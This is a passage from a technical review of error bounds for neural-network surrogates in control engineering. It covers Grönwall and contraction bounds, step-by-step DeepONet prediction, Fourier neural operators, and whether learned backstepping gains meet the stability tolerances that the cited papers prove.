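This bound is the same form of Grönwall's inequality used earlier to bound a PINN's error from its residual, with a constant $\epsilon$ and no starting error. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 2$ per second, the bound is 0.032 after one second and 110 after five. For the plant $\dot x = 2x$ and the network $N(x) = 2x + 0.01$, the error equals the bound, so no tighter bound can be derived from $\epsilon$ and $L$ alone.

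Making the network more accurate extends the allowed prediction time only a little. If the tolerance is 0.1, the bound allows predictions of up to 1.5 seconds, or 2.7 seconds with a network ten times as accurate.

Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, state the same bound with the network's Lipschitz constant in place of the plant's, and conclude that a network with a small error can still produce diverging predictions if that constant is large. Suppose the network above also has a ripple, $N(x) = 2x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Its error is still at most 0.01, but its Lipschitz constant is 12, so their bound after one second is 136, while the bound with the plant's constant is still 0.032. Both bounds are valid, so the prediction error stays within 0.032 despite the ripple. The danger is that $\epsilon$ often comes from an average over training data, and a prediction can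 drift to states where the error is much larger.

The version with the plant's constant uses the network's error at the predicted states, which an engineer can compute in advance. If the predicted trajectory always stays inside the certified region and more than $E(t)$ from its edge, the real trajectory cannot leave the region.

Janvier and Meunier also calculate the prediction error after two short steps of length $\Delta t$. It is $2\Delta t$ times the network's error plus $\Delta t^2$ times a term that contains the error in the network's derivatives. Ordinary training, which compares only the values of $f$ and $N$, does not penalise this second term. Training on whole simulated trajectories does, but it requires far more computation.

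### Contraction

The residual bound for $\dot x = -2x$ was at first far too large because a Lipschitz constant does not distinguish converging trajectories from diverging ones. A better measure is the smallest number $\mu$ for which

$$(x-y)\cdot\big(f(x)-f(y)\big) \le \mu\,\|x-y\|^2$$

at all pairs of states. It gives $\dot E \le \mu E + \epsilon$, so $\mu$ can replace $L$ in Grönwall's bound. If $\mu$ is negative, the system is contracting, which means that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. With contraction at rate 2 and $\epsilon = 0.01$,

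$$E(T) \le 0.005\,\big(1 - e^{-2T}\big)$$

so the error never exceeds 0.005, as in that example. At that size, the plant shrinks the error by 0.01 per second, as fast as the network can add to it.

| $\mu$ | Bound after 1 s | Bound after 5 s | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 110 | grows exponentially |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | grows in proportion to time |
| −2 | 0.0043 | 0.0050 | stays below 0.005 |

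The same plant can appear in more than one row. For a pendulum with friction, nearby trajectories converge near the hanging position. Near the upright position, they separate at a rate of about 3 per second with the motor off, but a balancing controller makes them converge. An undamped oscillator belongs in the middle row because it neither corrects a timing error nor amplifies it.

*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) compares error bounds for learned control with and without contraction. Without contraction, the bound on tracking error grows exponentially with time, though it can still be enough for a safety proof in model predictive control (MPC). With contraction, the bound is proportional to the learning error and still holds under external disturbances.

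The value of $\mu$ depends on the norm used to measure distance. The matrix with rows $(-1, 100)$ and $(0, -2)$, used earlier to show the limits of residual bounds, has $\mu \approx 48.5$ in the Euclidean norm even though all its solutions decay. If the norm weights the second variable by 100, $\mu$ is about −0.79 and the system contracts. An error of 0.01 in the second equation then has size 1, so the bound is about 1.3. This is much larger than 0.01 but realistic, because such an error does shift the first variable by 0.5.

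Contraction also need not hold at every step. Bishop's *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) describes a system that picks one of two maps at random. One map stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 10/9 and halves the second, and the other swaps these factors. A single step can increase a distance by 11 per cent. Over two steps the average factor is below 0.9, because half the time the system uses both maps and multiplies each coordinate by 5/9. For systems that contract on average, Bishop proves that some recurrent network tracks the state to any desired accuracy for unlimited time, even with random inputs. This is an existence result, and it bounds the error only on average over the randomness.

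An engineer can train the surrogate itself to contract. *Learning Stable Controlled Dynamical Systems via Input-Contraction Neural Differential Models* (2026) does this and derives a bound that also allows for differences in the input. Its theorem assumes that the training penalty for failing to contract is exactly zero. A zero penalty at sample points does not prove contraction everywhere, so contraction must be certified separately.

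A contracting surrogate is useful only if the plant contracts too. In a contracting autonomous system with a resting state, every trajectory converges to that state, so the surrogate would predict that a plant that oscillates forever comes to rest. Janvier and Meunier give a similar reason for avoiding contraction penalties when the plant is chaotic.

#### Chaotic motion

A chaotic system stays in a bounded region, but nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average. The prediction error grows until it is about as large as the region and then stops, while Grönwall's bound keeps growing. In the Lorenz system the average rate is about 0.9 per unit of time, so an error of 0.001 typically reaches 1 after fewer than eight units. After that, a surrogate can no longer predict the state, though it may still give the right averages and range of motion.

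Measurements can stop the error from growing. *Continuous Data Assimilation with Learned Surrogate Dynamics* (2026) continuously pulls the surrogate's state towards the measured state. Suppose the plant is $\dot x = 2x$ and the correction is four times the difference between the two states. The error then changes at rate $2 - 4 = -2$, as in a contracting system, and stays below 0.005. For its more complicated systems, the paper proves that, with high probability, the error settles to a level proportional to the learning error, provided the correction outweighs the separation of trajectories and the measurements are dense enough. The measurements keep an estimate of the present state accurate, but a forecast of the next five seconds has no future measurements to correct it, so its error grows as before.

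### What autonomy saves

In an autonomous system, moving forward by $s$ seconds and then by $t$ seconds is the same as moving forward by $s + t$. A network that has learned a 0.1-second step can therefore predict ten seconds by running 100 times on its own output. Its training data have to cover only the states, and the pendulum's state is two numbers.

Let $\delta$ be the largest error of one learned step, and let $\Lambda$ be the largest factor by which the exact step can stretch the distance between two states. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most $\Lambda$ and adds at most $\delta$, so after $n$ steps

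$$E_n \le \delta\,\frac{\Lambda^n - 1}{\Lambda - 1}$$

For $L = 2$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, $\Lambda$ is at most $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. After one second the bound is then $28.9\,\delta$.

This simple account no longer holds when the motor torque changes with time. Suppose the torque can change every 0.1 seconds. A network that predicts all ten seconds at once has 100 torque values among its inputs, and even with only two possible torques there are about $10^{30}$ different signals. A network that predicts one step at a time has three inputs: the angle, the velocity and the current torque. The engineer can cover these three with data, but the errors accumulate over the steps.

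Janvier and Meunier point out that a time-dependent system can always be made autonomous by treating time as an extra state. This works well for friction that varies with the time of day, since the network need only cover 24 hours. It is less useful for a torque that an operator chooses freely, because each possible torque signal would give a different autonomous system and the network would have to learn all of them.

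Some methods also compromise between one long prediction and many short ones. *F³NO* (Wu, Jing and Lee, 2026) predicts a segment of several snapshots directly, then restarts from the last one. Longer segments mean fewer restarts but a harder function to learn. The paper uses segments of 4 snapshots for three of its five test equations (one of them chaotic), 10 for shallow water and 19 for Burgers' equation.

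### A recursive bound for changing inputs

Lin, Moya and Zhang (2022), in *Learning the Dynamical Response of Nonlinear Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems*, apply the step-by-step approach to a deep operator network (DeepONet). The network takes the current state, a few values of the input signal during the next step, and the step's length. It returns the state at the end of the step, from which the next prediction starts.

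The error bound rests on two assumptions. The plant's law of motion $f(x,u)$ must be Lipschitz in both the state and the input, with a constant $C_1$. The input signals must also come from a compact set of continuous functions, which in practice limits both their size and how fast they can change. The set of all continuous torques between −2 and 2 N m is not compact, because it contains oscillations of every frequency, and a fixed number of samples per step would miss the fast ones.

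#### The error from sampling the input

Suppose the sampled version of the input differs from the true input by at most $\kappa$ during any step of length $h$. The exact response to the sampled input then differs from the exact response to the true input. By Grönwall's inequality, each step adds at most

$$\bar e = C_1 h\,\kappa\,e^{C_1 h}$$

and the total after $n$ steps is at most $\bar e\,(\Lambda^n - 1)/(\Lambda - 1)$ with $\Lambda = e^{C_1 h}$. This error would remain even if the network were perfect.

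In an example with $C_1 = 2$, the input is $\sin(t/2)$, with its value held constant for steps of 0.1 seconds. The signal changes by at most 0.05 during a step, so $\kappa = 0.05$ and $\bar e = 0.012$. After one second the bound is 0.35. Halving the step halves $\kappa$ and reduces the bound to 0.17. If a digital controller actually holds the torque constant during each step, $\kappa$ is zero and this part of the error disappears.

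Song and colleagues prove a similar estimate with separate constants for the state and the input. They also require a single compact set of states that the system cannot leave under any admissible input. Without such a set, a plant like $\dot x = x^2 + u$ can reach infinity in finite time, and no single Lipschitz constant covers the whole trajectory.

#### The error from the network

For the network's own error, Lin and colleagues start from the universal approximation theorem. It guarantees that some weights reproduce the exact step to within $\bar e$. They then suppose that the DeepONet is "well trained" and therefore satisfies this inequality. If the exact step has Lipschitz constant $C_2$, the two errors together give

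$$\|x_n - \check x_n\| \le \left(\frac{\Lambda^n - 1}{\Lambda - 1} + \frac{C_2^n - 1}{C_2 - 1}\right)\bar e$$

where $\check x_n$ is the network's prediction after $n$ steps.

The error assumed here comes from an existence theorem, which is the mistake described earlier. The supposition also makes the network's accuracy depend on how the input is sampled, although the two are unrelated. If the torque is constant during each step, $\bar e$ is zero, and the formula would imply a perfect prediction.

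The fix is to replace $\bar e$ in the second term with a one-step error $\delta$ established for the trained network, for instance from samples and a Lipschitz constant. The same proof then holds, as long as $\delta$ bounds the error at every state and input that the prediction passes through. In the example, $\delta = 0.001$ adds only 0.029 after one second to the 0.35 from sampling, so sampling the input more finely would help much more than improving the network.

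#### The bound and the experiments

Lin and colleagues tested their method on a pendulum whose Lipschitz constant is about 14.7 in ordinary units. Over ten seconds, the bound multiplies the input error by about $10^{64}$. Measuring the velocity in better-suited units reduces the exponential factor to $e^{38}$, which is still too large to be useful. Yet with a torque that damped the motion, the average relative error over 100 starting states was 0.8 per cent in the angle and 1.1 per cent in the velocity. Damping makes errors shrink over time, an effect that a Lipschitz constant cannot represent.

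In another test, the network predicted the motion of an oscillating pendulum well with steps of 0.1 seconds but failed with steps of 0.00025 seconds. The shorter steps add up 40,000 errors over a ten-second prediction instead of 100, and the error of one step does not shrink in proportion to its length. Lin and colleagues solved this by multiplying the network's time derivative by the step length in each update, so that a shorter step also makes a smaller error. The relative errors were then 7.7 per cent in the angle and 11.3 per cent in the velocity.

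They also predicted 20 seconds of the Lorenz system and report excellent agreement. At the average rate of separation, a small error would grow by a factor of about 70 million in that time. But the rate varies greatly across the region, and they show only one starting state, so the test gives little evidence about predictions from other starting states.

### A bound that does not grow with time

For some autonomous systems, a surrogate can avoid time steps. In *Neural Vector Field Transformations*, Andrew Qing He (2026) trains an invertible network $F_\theta$ that maps the plant's state to new coordinates in which the motion follows a simple known formula $\Psi_t$, such as rotation around a circle. To predict the state at any time $t$, the surrogate transforms the initial state, applies the formula, and transforms the result back.

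Let $F$ be the exact transformation. If $F_\theta$ is within $\epsilon$ of $F$ everywhere on the relevant set, and its inverse is within $\epsilon'$ of the exact inverse, the prediction error at time $t$ is at most

$$\epsilon' + \text{Lip}(F^{-1})\,\text{Lip}(\Psi_t)\,\epsilon$$

where Lip stands for the Lipschitz constant. Rotation at a constant speed preserves distances, so $\text{Lip}(\Psi_t) = 1$. With $\text{Lip}(F^{-1}) = 2$ and both errors equal to 0.01, the bound is 0.03 after one second and after one year.

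An exact transformation exists only if the simple motion has the same periods, growth rates and similar properties as the plant. The bound also assumes that the plant and the surrogate share the same $\Psi_t$. If training leaves the period 1 per cent off, the prediction is half a turn out after 50 turns, however accurate $F_\theta$ is. If the plant is unstable, the simple motion is too. For $\dot x = 2x$, $\text{Lip}(\Psi_t)$ is $e^{2t}$, so the bound again grows exponentially with time.

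The method also requires the error in $F_\theta$ to be uniformly small. The paper identifies this as the main difficulty, and its experiments do not certify it. On a swinging pendulum, the method's average error was 0.042 over 30 units of time and hardly grew. A network that took time as an input and trained on the first five units had an error of 0.093 over those five units and 5.3 over all 30. On an easier problem without repeating motion, however, this kind of network was eight times as accurate as the method within its training period and trained in 9 minutes instead of 103. The tests go up to six dimensions, and learning a self-sustained oscillation from data alone remains unsolved.

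These results do not carry over directly to a changing input. The bound depends on a single motion that follows the same law at every moment, and changing the torque changes that law.

### Two flows with changing boundaries

*No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (Winkler and Stoll, 2026) compares eight surrogates on two simulated flows that start up over one second. One is the film of liquid between a rotating pad and a silicon wafer during polishing. The other is the wake behind a cylinder, where vortices break away alternately from the two sides. The study proves no error bound, but its results fit the distinction between plants in which the effect of past states fades and those in which it persists.

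The film adjusts to its moving boundaries within about 1.6 milliseconds, so its state depends almost entirely on the current input. Feeding a network's earlier predictions back into it therefore provides almost no information here, and it adds errors. A network that predicted the whole period at once had an error of 2.7 per cent in the accumulated stress on the wafer, compared with 13 per cent for the best step-by-step network.

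The wake keeps oscillating after its input has stopped changing, and the timing of the vortices depends on everything that happened before. In predictions of this wake, the best step-by-step networks retained about 90 per cent of the oscillation's energy, while the networks that predicted all time steps at once retained 3 per cent or less.

The usual pointwise error made this failure harder to see. If a predicted oscillation has the right shape and size but is late by more than a sixth of a period, its root-mean-square error is larger than that of a flat line. At inflow speeds above the training range, a network that had lost the oscillation had an error of 1.10, lower than the 1.29 of a network that kept 75 per cent of the oscillation's energy. A bound on the distance between trajectories has the same weakness for any plant that oscillates without external forcing, because a small timing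 error eventually makes the distance large. An engineer who cares only about the size of the oscillation should bound that instead.

The study varied its inputs less than its title may suggest. Every start-up followed the same kind of ramp, and each wake test case reused a ramp from the training data but with a different inflow speed. The study therefore gives no evidence about input signals of a new shape.

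### Feedback creates its own inputs

A controller produces such signals. Lin and colleagues trained their pendulum network on torques between −2 and 2 N m. The earlier swing-up rule, which applies twice the torque of gravity, would require up to 9.8 N m for that pendulum, nearly five times the largest value in the training data. A one-step error bound for the training range therefore does not apply to this controller.

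If the network predicts one step with a constant torque, a uniform error bound over a box of states and torques covers every controller that stays in the box, however it chooses the torque. An average error does not give this guarantee. Guarantees are harder to obtain for a surrogate that takes whole torque signals as input. A controller that switches abruptly between −2 and 2 N m stays within the training range, but its signal is discontinuous and lies outside the compact set that the theorem assumes.

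The surrogate's errors can also change its own inputs. *On Approximating the Dynamic Response of Synchronous Generators via Operator Learning* (Moya, Mollaali and colleagues, 2023) connects a learned model of a generator to a simulator of the power grid. The simulator uses the predicted state to compute the currents and voltage that the generator model receives next, so a wrong prediction leads to a wrong input. Because these inputs are computed only as the simulation runs, the model cannot predict the whole period at once.

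To reduce the problem, Moya and colleagues collect the inputs that arise during such interaction, add them to the training data and retrain the network, so that the data is closer to what the network will encounter in use. But the retrained network behaves differently and may lead the simulation to new inputs, so an error bound based on the old data has to be checked again after each round.

Grönwall's inequality still gives an error bound for the closed loop, but the bound can be much too large. Suppose the plant is $\dot x = 2x + u$, the controller is $u = -4x$, and the learned model of the plant is wrong by at most 0.01. If the controller is treated as another source of error, the two Lipschitz constants add to $2 + 4 = 6$, and the bound after one second is 0.67. Substituting the controller into the plant first gives $\dot x = -2x$, and the error never exceeds 0.005. Song and colleagues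 likewise note that the stability constants change when a learned term depends on the state. The engineer therefore has to analyse contraction for the plant and controller together, over a region that the closed loop does not leave.

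## Surrogates for operators: partial differential equations and delays

The pendulum's state is two numbers, so a surrogate for one time step is an ordinary function. The state of a heated rod is its whole temperature profile, which changes according to a partial differential equation (PDE), so even a one-step surrogate for the rod maps one function to another. A delay between a controller and its plant has a similar effect, because the controller must account for every command it has sent that has not yet arrived.

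### DeepONets and Fourier neural operators

A deep operator network (DeepONet) consists of two networks. The branch network receives the values of the input function $u$ at $m$ fixed points, called sensors, and returns $p$ numbers $b_k$. The trunk network receives a position $y$ and returns $p$ numbers $\tau_k(y)$. The prediction at $y$ is

$$\mathcal N(u)(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k(u)\,\tau_k(y)$$

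For the rod, $u$ could be the current temperature profile and $\mathcal N(u)$ the profile one second later. The trunk supplies $p$ fixed curves, and the branch determines how much of each to use.

A Fourier neural operator (FNO) works with the function's values on an evenly spaced grid. Each layer splits its input $v$ into waves with a Fourier transform $\mathcal F$, keeps a limited number of low frequencies, multiplies their coefficients by learned matrices $R$, and transforms the result back. It then adds a learned linear map $W$ of the values at each grid point and applies the activation $\sigma$:

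$$v_{\text{next}}(x) = \sigma\Big(W v(x) + \mathcal F^{-1}\big(R\cdot \mathcal F v\big)(x)\Big)$$

The weights do not depend on the grid spacing, so the same FNO can run on a finer grid. Its output is also not limited to combinations of fixed curves.

### Three sources of error in a DeepONet

Lanthaler and colleagues treat a DeepONet as a chain of three maps. An encoder $\mathcal E$ reads the sensors, an approximator $\mathcal A$ turns the $m$ readings into $p$ coefficients, and a reconstructor $\mathcal R$ combines the trunk's curves. To separate their errors, let $\mathcal D$ be a rule that rebuilds an input function from its sensor readings, and $\mathcal P$ a rule that picks $p$ coefficients for an output function. For the true operator $\mathcal G$,

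$$\mathcal G(u) - \mathcal N(u) = \big[\mathcal G(u) - \mathcal{RP}\mathcal G(u)\big] + \big[\mathcal{RP}\mathcal G(u) - \mathcal{RP}\mathcal G(\mathcal{DE}u)\big] + \big[\mathcal{RP}\mathcal G(\mathcal{DE}u) - \mathcal{RA}\mathcal E u\big]$$

The first bracket is the reconstruction error, the second comes from encoding and the third from the approximator.

Encoding discards the input's values between sensors. Suppose the input is the pendulum's torque over ten seconds, with a sensor every 0.1 seconds. A torque proportional to $\sin(10\pi t)$ is zero at every sensor, so the DeepONet returns the same output for it as for zero torque.

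Reconstruction is difficult when the output contains a sharp front that can be anywhere. For example, if the output jumps from 0 to 1 at a position drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, approximating it by the average profile plus a combination of $p$ fixed curves leaves a root-mean-square error of about $1/(\pi\sqrt p)$, even with the best choice of curves. The error is 0.032 with 100 curves, and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000. The largest error is at least 0.5 for any $p$, because the curves are continuous. Lanthaler and colleagues derive lower bounds of this kind from the eigenvalues of the outputs' covariance, which measure how many independent directions the outputs vary in.

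The approximator is an ordinary network that maps $m$ numbers to $p$ numbers, so the earlier results on network size apply to it. With 100 sensors, for example, it has 100 inputs.

### When the required size explodes

More accuracy requires more sensors, and more sensors give the approximator more inputs. As the allowed error shrinks, the storage a surrogate needs therefore grows much faster than it would in a fixed number of dimensions, even for operators that return a single number. Suppose the input is a sum of waves whose $j$-th coefficient lies between $-1/j^2$ and $1/j^2$, and the output changes by at most as much as the coefficient that changes most. We can divide the set of inputs into boxes with sides of $2\epsilon$. In each box, the operator can have a bump of height $\epsilon$ that points up or down, independently of the other boxes. A surrogate with an error below $\epsilon$ must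 get every direction right, so it must store at least one bit per box. There are about 2.6 million boxes for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and about $10^{23}$ for $\epsilon = 0.001$.

Samuel Lanthaler and Andrew Stuart proved that if an operator is known only to be Lipschitz, or to have a certain number of derivatives, the number of parameters needed to approximate it to error $\epsilon$ can grow exponentially in a power of $1/\epsilon$. Extra derivatives slow this growth but don't remove it. The result covers both DeepONets and FNOs. Taniguchi and Sonoda (2026), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Picard-Type Operator Learning in Nonlinear Parabolic PDEs*, call this growth the curse of parametric complexity and list several classes of PDE whose solution operators avoid it.

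Lanthaler and colleagues proved for four equations that some DeepONet reaches an error of $\epsilon$ with a size that grows only like a power of $1/\epsilon$. The four are an ordinary differential equation with a forcing term, a linear equation for steady diffusion through a varying material, a reaction–diffusion equation and a conservation law that can form shocks. Lanthaler and Stuart extended the result to Hamilton–Jacobi equations, with an architecture that follows the equation's characteristic curves. Each proof uses the structure of its particular equation, so a control engineer with a different PDE cannot assume that the result carries over.

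### Generalisation bounds for time-stepping

Between 2025 and 2026, theorists turned this structure into bounds on the number of training samples. Chen, Krishnan and Yang (2025), in *Error Analysis for Learning the Time-Stepping Operator of Evolutionary PDEs*, study networks that copy one step of a numerical solver. For the reaction–diffusion equation $u_t = \Delta u + f(u)$, an implicit step of length $\Delta t$ solves

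$$u^1 = (1 - \Delta t\,\Delta)^{-1}\big(u^0 + \Delta t\, f(u^1)\big)$$

by inserting a guess for $u^1$ on the right and repeating. Each pass applies $f$ at every point separately and then a fixed linear map. Although the profile may have hundreds of grid values, the nonlinear function $f$ only ever takes one number at a time.

Let $d$ be the largest number of inputs to any nonlinear piece of the step, and $n$ the number of training samples. The mean squared error falls like $n^{-2/(2+d)}\log n$, down to a floor set by the encoding. If $d = 2$, halving the root-mean-square error takes about 16 times as many samples. For an unstructured function of 100 grid values, $d = 100$, and halving the error would take about $5\times10^{30}$ times as many samples.

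The theorem assumes noise-free data and a network that minimises the training loss exactly. Its constants are unspecified, so it gives a rate but cannot certify a particular network. It bounds only the average error of a single step.

Taniguchi and Sonoda analyse the repeated passes themselves. If each pass shrinks the distance between two guesses by a factor $\delta < 1$, stopping after $\ell$ passes leaves an error of at most

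$$\frac{M\delta^\ell}{1-\delta}$$

at every point, where $M$ limits the size of the solution. With $\delta = 0.5$ and ten passes, this is 0.2 per cent of $M$. In their bound, the error from finite data does not grow with the number of passes, so a deeper network that imitates the solver costs nothing statistically. However, the shrinking usually holds only over a short horizon. If $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of 5 per second and diffusion does not raise the largest value, $\delta = 0.5$ allows 0.1 seconds. Longer predictions chain several blocks. The guarantee covers a predictor chosen from an idealised class of such iterations and then implemented as a network. An FNO whose weights come from ordinary gradient descent may not be that predictor.

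### Learning the gain of a boundary controller

Many PDE plants can be controlled only at an edge, for example by a heater at one end of a rod. Backstepping, a standard way to design such controllers, requires solving an auxiliary equation for the controller's gain. In 2023, Luke Bhan, Yuanyuan Shi and Miroslav Krstic proposed using a neural operator to solve this equation. Their transport example is simple enough that the whole stability argument fits in a few lines.

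Material moves through a pipe from $x = 1$ to $x = 0$ in one second, and the value at the outlet feeds back into the whole pipe with strength $\beta(x)$:

$$u_t(x,t) = u_x(x,t) + \beta(x)\,u(0,t), \qquad u(1,t) = U(t)$$

The controller sets the inlet value $U$. With $\beta = 2$ everywhere and $U = 0$, the state grows about fivefold every second. Backstepping introduces a new variable

$$w(x,t) = u(x,t) - \int_0^x k(s)\,u(x-s,t)\,ds$$

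and chooses the kernel $k$ so that the feedback disappears, which leaves $w_t = w_x$. Substitution shows that $k$ must satisfy

$$k(x) = -\beta(x) + \int_0^x \beta(x-y)\,k(y)\,dy$$

The controller $U(t) = \int_0^1 k(1-y)\,u(y,t)\,dy$ makes $w$ zero at the inlet, so after one second $w$ is zero throughout the pipe, and therefore $u$ is too. For $\beta = 2$ the kernel is $-2e^{2x}$, which falls from −2 to −14.8.

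A network that maps $\beta$ to $k$ helps when $\beta$ changes during operation or the controller has to estimate it. For a pipe whose $\beta$ is constant and known, an engineer can solve the kernel equation once, without a network.

#### From continuity to a stable loop

The first step is to show that similar plants have similar kernels. Suppose two plants have coefficients $\beta$ that satisfy $|\beta| \le 2$ and differ by at most $\Delta$. Subtracting their kernel equations and applying Grönwall's inequality shows that the kernels differ by at most $e^4\Delta \approx 55\Delta$.

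The map from $\beta$ to $k$ is therefore continuous, so a universal approximation theorem for operators applies on any compact set of coefficients. Shared bounds on the coefficients' size and slope are enough for compactness, as they were for the torque signals earlier. For every $\epsilon > 0$, the theorem gives a neural operator whose kernel $\hat k$ is within $\epsilon$ of $k$ for every $\beta$ in the set.

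Now let the controller use $\hat k$ while the analysis keeps the exact $k$. Inside the pipe nothing changes, but $w$ is no longer zero at the inlet:

$$w(1,t) = \int_0^1 \big(\hat k - k\big)(1-y)\,u(y,t)\,dy$$

To limit this disturbance, one has to express $u$ through $w$. For this plant the inverse transformation is $u(x) = w(x) - \int_0^x \beta(x-y)\,w(y)\,dy$. If $W$ is the largest value of $|w|$ in the pipe, then $|u(x)| \le (1+2x)W$, and so

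$$|w(1,t)| \le \epsilon\, W\int_0^1 (1+2y)\,dy = 2\epsilon W$$

The values in the pipe are the inlet values of the last second. If $2\epsilon < 1$, each new inlet value is smaller than the largest inlet value of the previous second by a fixed factor, so $w$ and $u$ decay exponentially to zero. The tolerance is $\epsilon^* = 0.5$, about 3 per cent of the kernel's largest value.

Calculating this number required the exact inverse transformation. Proofs for more complicated plants usually rely on the general estimate that a kernel no larger than $\bar k$ has an inverse kernel no larger than $\bar k e^{\bar k}$. With $\bar k = 14.8$, that estimate reduces $\epsilon^*$ from 0.5 to about $5\times10^{-8}$ for the same pipe and controller.

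The tolerance of 0.5 also has to cover errors in $\beta$. By the continuity estimate, an error of 0.009 in $\beta$ could use up the whole tolerance, even if the network made no error.

### Whether trained networks meet the tolerance

Later work has extended the argument to many plants, with the same gap between theorem and network each time. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Operators for Adaptive Control of Traffic Flow Models*, control stop-and-go waves on a simulated 600-metre road. They do not know how quickly drivers adjust their speed, so the controller estimates the resulting coefficient and a DeepONet recomputes the two kernels. Their formula for the tolerance is

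$$\epsilon_0 = \frac{\sqrt{2d-1}}{2\sqrt{\mu e^k L_1}}$$

where $\mu$ is a wave speed, $L_1$ depends on the size of the inverse kernels, and $d$ and $k$ come from the stability proof. They give no value for it. The largest kernel errors in their simulation were 0.0012 and 0.0025, which nobody can compare with an unevaluated formula. The controller ran up to 150 times as fast as one that solves the kernel equations. Its training data came from only ten coefficient functions, sampled repeatedly as the estimates changed.

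Two other papers give enough detail for a reader to calculate the tolerance. *Operator Learning for Backstepping Control of Parabolic Equations on Time-Varying Domains* (Yan, Liu and Han, 2026) considers a plant governed by a reaction–diffusion equation on an interval whose length changes with time, as in crystal growth. The loop is stable if $\mu_0 - C_0\epsilon > 0$, and the paper gives explicit expressions for both constants. In the paper's simulation, the length reaches 1.5 and the kernel's magnitude reaches about 22, so the condition requires $\epsilon$ to be below about $4\times10^{-16}$. Double-precision arithmetic stores numbers near 22 in steps of $3.6\times10^{-15}$, so even a kernel that is exact except for rounding could fail the condition. The DeepONet used had a mean relative test error of 0.06 per cent, and the controller still stabilised the simulated plant.

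The tolerance is even smaller for the reaction–diffusion plant in *DeepONet of Dynamic Event-Triggered Backstepping Boundary Control for Reaction-Diffusion PDEs* (Yuan, Wang and Diagne, 2025). When the diffusion coefficient is 1, the paper's kernel bound is $2\bar\lambda e^{4\bar\lambda}$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the largest reaction coefficient. The paper sets $\bar\lambda = 50$, which makes the bound $7\times10^{88}$, and the bound on the inverse kernel contains the exponential of that number. The resulting tolerance $\epsilon^*$ has about $10^{88}$ zeros after the decimal point. The theorem also does not cover the simulated plant, because it requires a boundary coefficient above 25.5 and the simulation uses 10.

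These figures reflect the estimates in the proofs, as the pipe example shows, and are probably a poor guide to how accurate a gain the plants need. But they mean that the theorems guarantee nothing about the particular networks in the simulations.

Both papers also build the transformation from the learned kernel instead of the exact one. The error then appears inside the domain and, for Yuan and colleagues, also at the boundary. Both proofs therefore require the kernel's derivatives to be accurate as well as its values. The universal approximation theorem they cite bounds only the error in the values, so this step needs a theorem that covers derivatives. Yan and colleagues do penalise derivative errors during training. Krstic (2026), in *Adaptive and Neural Operator Control of Nonlinear Volterra Hyperbolic PDEs*, keeps the exact kernel in the analysis, as in the pipe example, and needs only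 the values to be accurate.

#### Changing plants

The theorems differ mainly in what they allow to change. For a moving boundary, Yan and colleagues prove decay only up to a chosen final time, because an infinite time interval is not compact. If the motion is periodic, the controller can reuse the kernel in every period, but the learned kernel may jump by up to $2\epsilon$ at the start of each new period. They avoid the jump by giving the trunk network the sine and cosine of time instead of time itself.

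In event-triggered control, the controller acts only when a monitored quantity crosses a threshold. Yuan and colleagues hold the boundary input constant between such events and prove a minimum time between them, which rules out infinitely many events in a finite time. Zhang, Auriol and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Triggered Gain Scheduling of 2×2 Linear Hyperbolic PDEs via Neural Operators*, instead hold the gains constant between events and recompute them at each one, for plants whose coefficients drift with time. A neural operator took 1.1 milliseconds per update, compared with 208 for a numerical solver. Their theorem requires that the coefficients change slowly enough and come from a compact set, and that the network's error be "small enough". They point out that bounds on the coefficients and their slopes do not guarantee compactness.

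Krstic's controller learns an unknown nonlinear plant while it runs and passes each new estimate to the network. The theorem assumes that the estimates never become too steep, but the update law limits only their size. The network had a relative test error of 0.0008, but in the closed loop its deviation from the exact kernel settled at about 0.02. The estimates produced during adaptation may not resemble the test data. The simulated plant still came to rest, although the estimate never reached the true coefficient, because a state near zero provides no further information for correcting it.

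#### Fredholm gains

In the pipe, $w(x)$ depends only on the state between 0 and $x$. Some plants need a Fredholm transformation, which integrates over the whole domain. In *Rapid Fredholm Stabilization of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky Equation with Unrestricted, Spatially-Varying Anti-Diffusion*, Bhan, Krstic and Shi (2026) use one for an equation that describes flame fronts and thin liquid films. The gain depends on all the plant's eigenvalues, so they prove continuity through the eigenfunctions instead of through a Grönwall estimate. They also need two boundary inputs, because a single one cannot stabilise the plant when two unstable eigenvalues coincide.

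Their tolerance for one plant is

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{\sqrt{\kappa\, m\,(\bar\nu - \omega)}}{c_2\,\Lambda}$$

Here $\bar\nu - \omega$ is the decay rate the engineer is willing to give up, $\kappa$ is a fraction chosen in the proof, $m$ measures how far the eigenfunctions are from orthogonal, $c_2$ is the norm of the inverse transformation, and $\Lambda$ measures how strongly the boundary input drives the plant. For fixed $\bar\nu$, giving up four times as much decay rate doubles the tolerance. An engineer could in principle compute the tolerance for a single plant. For a whole class of plants, Bhan and colleagues prove only that some positive tolerance exists, using a compactness argument that does not give its size.

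The paper states that it does not verify the inequality for its numerically computed gains, and it tests its FNO by simulation. The network has 329,281 parameters and was trained on 1,400 plants. The table compares it, on 200 new plants, with conventional calculations that use a limited number of modes.

| Method | Time per gain | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 modes | 0.23 ms | 26% |
| 64 modes | 1.1 ms | 3.7% |
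| 512 modes | 153 ms | 0.89% |
| 1,024 modes | 815 ms | reference |
| FNO on a graphics card | 2.6 ms | 0.13% |

Every method reduced the size of the state in all 200 cases, including the gain that was wrong by 26 per cent, so the simulations do not show where stability would be lost. Every simulation also started from the same small disturbance, while the theorem covers all initial states up to a certain size, which the paper does not give either.

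None of these six papers reports both a numerical $\epsilon^*$ and evidence that its trained network meets it. The check can be easy for a single plant. In the pipe example, an engineer can insert $\hat k$ into the kernel equation and compute the residual, the amount by which the two sides differ. If the residual is at most $\bar r$ everywhere, the kernel error is at most $e^2\bar r$, so a residual below 0.067 proves that the error is below 0.5. The check takes one evaluation of the integral. A controller could repeat it for every new gain and fall back on a numerical solver when the check fails.

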